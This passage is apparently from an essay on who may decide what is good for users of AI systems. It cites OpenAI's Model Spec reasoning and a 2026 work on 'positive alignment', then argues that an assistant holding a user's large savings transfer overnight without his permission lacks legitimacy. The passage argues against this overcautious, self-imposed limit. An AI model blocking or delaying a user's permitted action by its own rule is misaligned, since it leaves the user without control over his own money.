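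In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives a related reason for not letting its models choose which instructions to obey. If the company trained them to choose by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to judgments about what is good for each user. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favors AI designed to help people flourish, asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. For Daniel's savings, the individual has the best claim. If a legislature required a night's wait for every large transfer, he could vote against the people who passed the rule. He has no vote in the company that runs his assistant, so the company should get his permission before it holds his money.
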